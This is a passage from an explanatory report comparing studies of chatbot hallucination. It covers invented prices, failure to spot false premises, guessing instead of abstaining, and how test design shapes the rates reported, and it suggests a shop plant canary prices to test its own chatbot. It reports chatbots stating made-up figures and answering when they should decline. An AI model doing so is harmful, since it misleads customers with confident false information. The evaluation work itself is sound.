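| ChatGPT's software prices (AIBuilder Marketplace) | The web | An amount that one page didn't support | 8 of 17 answers |
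| Product.ai's price answers | Not reported | A false price | 15% |
| False premises (Do and colleagues) | Five retrieved documents | Not identifying the false premise | 49.5% to 98.5% |
| False claims, reasoning on (*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*) | Memory | Not disagreeing | 26% to 42% |
| Guessing (Artificial Analysis) | Memory | A wrong answer instead of an abstention | 4% to 59% |

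Most of the differences between rows come from the tests. In the canary study, for example, one set of answers from Google's product gives three very different failure rates. The product answered 98% of the canaries, answered 37% of them falsely, and was wrong on about 3% of all the questions. How bad its hallucination rate looks therefore depends on which figure is quoted.

Differences within a row are better evidence about the systems, since the questions and the grading were the same. Even there, each system combines a model, search software, settings and instructions. The supplier's name is almost no basis for choosing or rejecting a chatbot. Gemini 3 Flash was behind the product that answered nearly every canary, while Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest guessing rate in Artificial Analysis's figures, though these are different models on different tests.

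Two findings recur despite the different designs. First, systems with the right documents perform similarly on questions those documents answer, but differ when they should decline to answer or correct a false premise. The canary study and IRB both found this, and the agents in the simulated shop likewise differed far more on descriptions than on prices. Second, wording changes the result, as it did with PhantomBench's invented names and the demands in the reasoning study.

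The price tests are closest to the hire shop's case in subject but differ most in design, because the assistants tested could quote prices from any source. A shop can run a cleaner test by making canaries on purpose. In a test copy of the price list, the owner replaces the child seat's price with "ask in the shop", then asks the chatbot what the seat costs. No review site lists that price and no model has memorized it, so the chatbot has made up any figure it gives, unless an old copy of the list is still among its documents.
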